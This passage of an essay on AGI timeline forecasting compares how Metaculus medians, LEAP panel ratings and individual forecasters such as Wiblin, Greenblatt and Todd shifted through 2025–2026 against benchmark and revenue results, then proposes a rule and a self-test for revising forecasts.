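Public forecasts on Metaculus followed a similar path. Barnett's (2020) question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a single system to pass a long Turing test, do well on written and programming tests, and assemble a complicated model car. The last column below converts each median into a yearly chance, assuming the chance is the same every year.

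| Date | Median | Years ahead | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 | 10% |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8.0 | 8% |
| Late January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 | 9% |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 | 9% |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 | 10% |
| November 2026 or later | April 2030 | about 3.4 | about 18% |

Wiblin gives the first and third values, and copies of the Metaculus page kept by Longterm Wiki give those for February and March.

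The median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved 28 months later during 2025, but thirteen of those months had passed without AGI. The implied yearly chance of AGI fell only from about 10% to 9%, then roughly doubled in 2026. Forecasters on Metaculus therefore reacted much more to the good news of 2026 than to the bad news of 2025. Most of the 2025 change had happened by October, but the values are too far apart in time to show how much of it followed the release of GPT-5 in August.

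Experts on the LEAP panel moved less. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on the Forecasting Research Institute's ten-level scale, where credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. Superforecasters started lower and moved about twice as far, while the public hardly moved. Those answers came before the mathematical results and the METR report of autumn 2026.

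### Bad news that didn't last

Some of the evidence that made people more pessimistic in 2025 turned out to be wrong. In January 2026 Wiblin argued that more than two thirds of reasoning models' improvement came from letting them think longer. Companies would have to pay for that extra thinking on every question, so he expected the gains to run out.

By July, Wiblin had largely withdrawn the argument he made in January. His *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites a Redwood Research analysis that found the cost of using AI to complete METR's tasks had stayed at about 3% of the cost of hiring a person. Models were thinking for longer mostly because people gave them bigger tasks. Wiblin called his January piece perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published, and changed his forecast so that AGI arrives about a year sooner.

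He made the opposite mistake about mathematics. In July he was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in the field, and said the renaissance he once expected had not arrived. Two months later OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

Greenblatt handled the disappointment of August 2025 better. He had expected more progress that year, but time horizons were still growing on or above their trend, which he took as evidence that progress would stay fairly fast for longer instead of levelling off soon after GPT-4. He later found that he had also been too cautious about some kinds of work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimates that AI's time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, though he had expected it to be only four times as long.

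### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

AGI forecasts can't be scored yet, but many shorter-range forecasts can. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a year and a half of predictions, including his own from the LEAP panel, with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
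| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue | $38 billion in September 2026 (AI 2027) | about $65 billion |

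Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most forecasters on FrontierMath, but even he didn't expect a score of 97% until 2030. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 looked on track. Only his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may prove too high.

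The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Researchers surveyed a year earlier had said about 27 years, so the forecast date had not moved earlier despite a year of rapid progress. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted something close to the actual result, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

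One of the two reasons Todd gives for his errors is that he often assumed benchmark scores rise by equal amounts, when low scores tend to rise by equal proportions. If a score has just gone from 2% to 4%, then once it reaches 10% it is more likely to go to 20% next than to 12%.

The other reason matters more for long-range forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between it and the old trend. Suppose time horizons double every seven months on the old trend and every four on the new one. After 21 months they would be 8 times as long on the old trend and 38 times as long on the new one. The halfway forecast, about 17 times, would be wrong if either trend continued. It may still be the best single guess, but a forecaster in this position should give a range that includes both trends.

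Todd correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Most forecasters agreed with him, so the same people could greatly underestimate how fast benchmark scores would rise and still be right about jobs.

### Should forecasters ignore setbacks?

Anyone who ignored bad news about AI in 2025 would have seemed right to do so by the end of 2026, but that doesn't necessarily mean such news is best ignored.

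But the forecasts in Todd's table were not independent tests, because the same rapid progress over those 18 months raised scores in mathematics and programming and brought in the revenue. The results for 2025 alone were also less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses forecasters who overshot and advises them, as a group, not to change their views much because of it.

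Epoch AI also points out that people can agree about benchmarks but disagree about AGI. Lifland disagrees with the founders of the company Mechanize, including Ege Erdil, mainly about how much a high benchmark score means for AGI. A surprising score should therefore move Lifland's AGI date much more than Erdil's.

The most important forecasts here are also still unresolved. Anthropic predicted what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that this is unlikely. Nobody has yet built a superhuman AI researcher. If 2028 ends without one, the later dates that forecasters gave in January 2026 will look much more accurate than they do now.

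Some of the bad news of 2025 was correct. The AI 2027 model did have a bug, and the group was right to fix it and accept the later date. The group's forecast has since returned to 2027, but on different evidence, so the return doesn't show that the original calculation was right.

### A rule for revising

The record supports correcting a known error fully and at once, but reacting slowly to any single release. A forecaster should move most of the way to a new trend only after about a year of results on several measures fits that trend better than the old one. Forecasters should treat good and bad news the same way.

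The time-horizon example shows why a year is about right. Suppose a forecaster thinks the doubling time is equally likely to be seven months or four, and that luck typically moves each half-year's result by half a doubling. If results match the faster trend exactly, her confidence in it should rise to 70% after six months, 84% after a year and 92% after eighteen months. One half-year back on the slower trend should then lower it only to 84%, but three in a row should return it to 50%. With noisier data, she should wait longer. Todd's experience roughly fits this. The faster trend began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, and by the end of 2025 he had stopped forecasting halfway between the two trends.

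By this rule, GPT-5's reception should hardly have moved anyone's forecast, since the broad measures stayed on trend. The November revision is harder to judge. Forecasters should take Anthropic's faster pace seriously because a year of scores supports it, but how much AI contributed to it is much less certain. Lifland's move of two years or more looks too large unless he had other strong evidence.

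If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, that would count against the rule of waiting for more data, because the people who moved their forecasts at once would have been right. The rule would also be wrong if single disappointing releases turned out to be good early warnings of slower progress. To test this, forecasters could list the next ten such releases as they happen and check the broad measures a year after each. If progress had slowed after eight of them, one bad release would deserve much more weight.

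Forecasters could also test themselves by publishing, every quarter, their probability for a fixed claim, such as an automated coder by the end of 2028. If a forecaster starts at probability p and reacts correctly to news, the squares of all their changes until the question is settled should add up to p(1 − p) on average. Starting from 50%, that is 0.25. Someone who went from 50% to 30%, then 60%, 30% and 60% again would already have reached 0.31, before the final change to 0% or 100%. A high total on one question could be bad luck. But if totals over dozens of questions were consistently too high, forecasters would be overreacting and should move even more slowly than this rule suggests. Consistently low totals would mean that a year is too long to wait.
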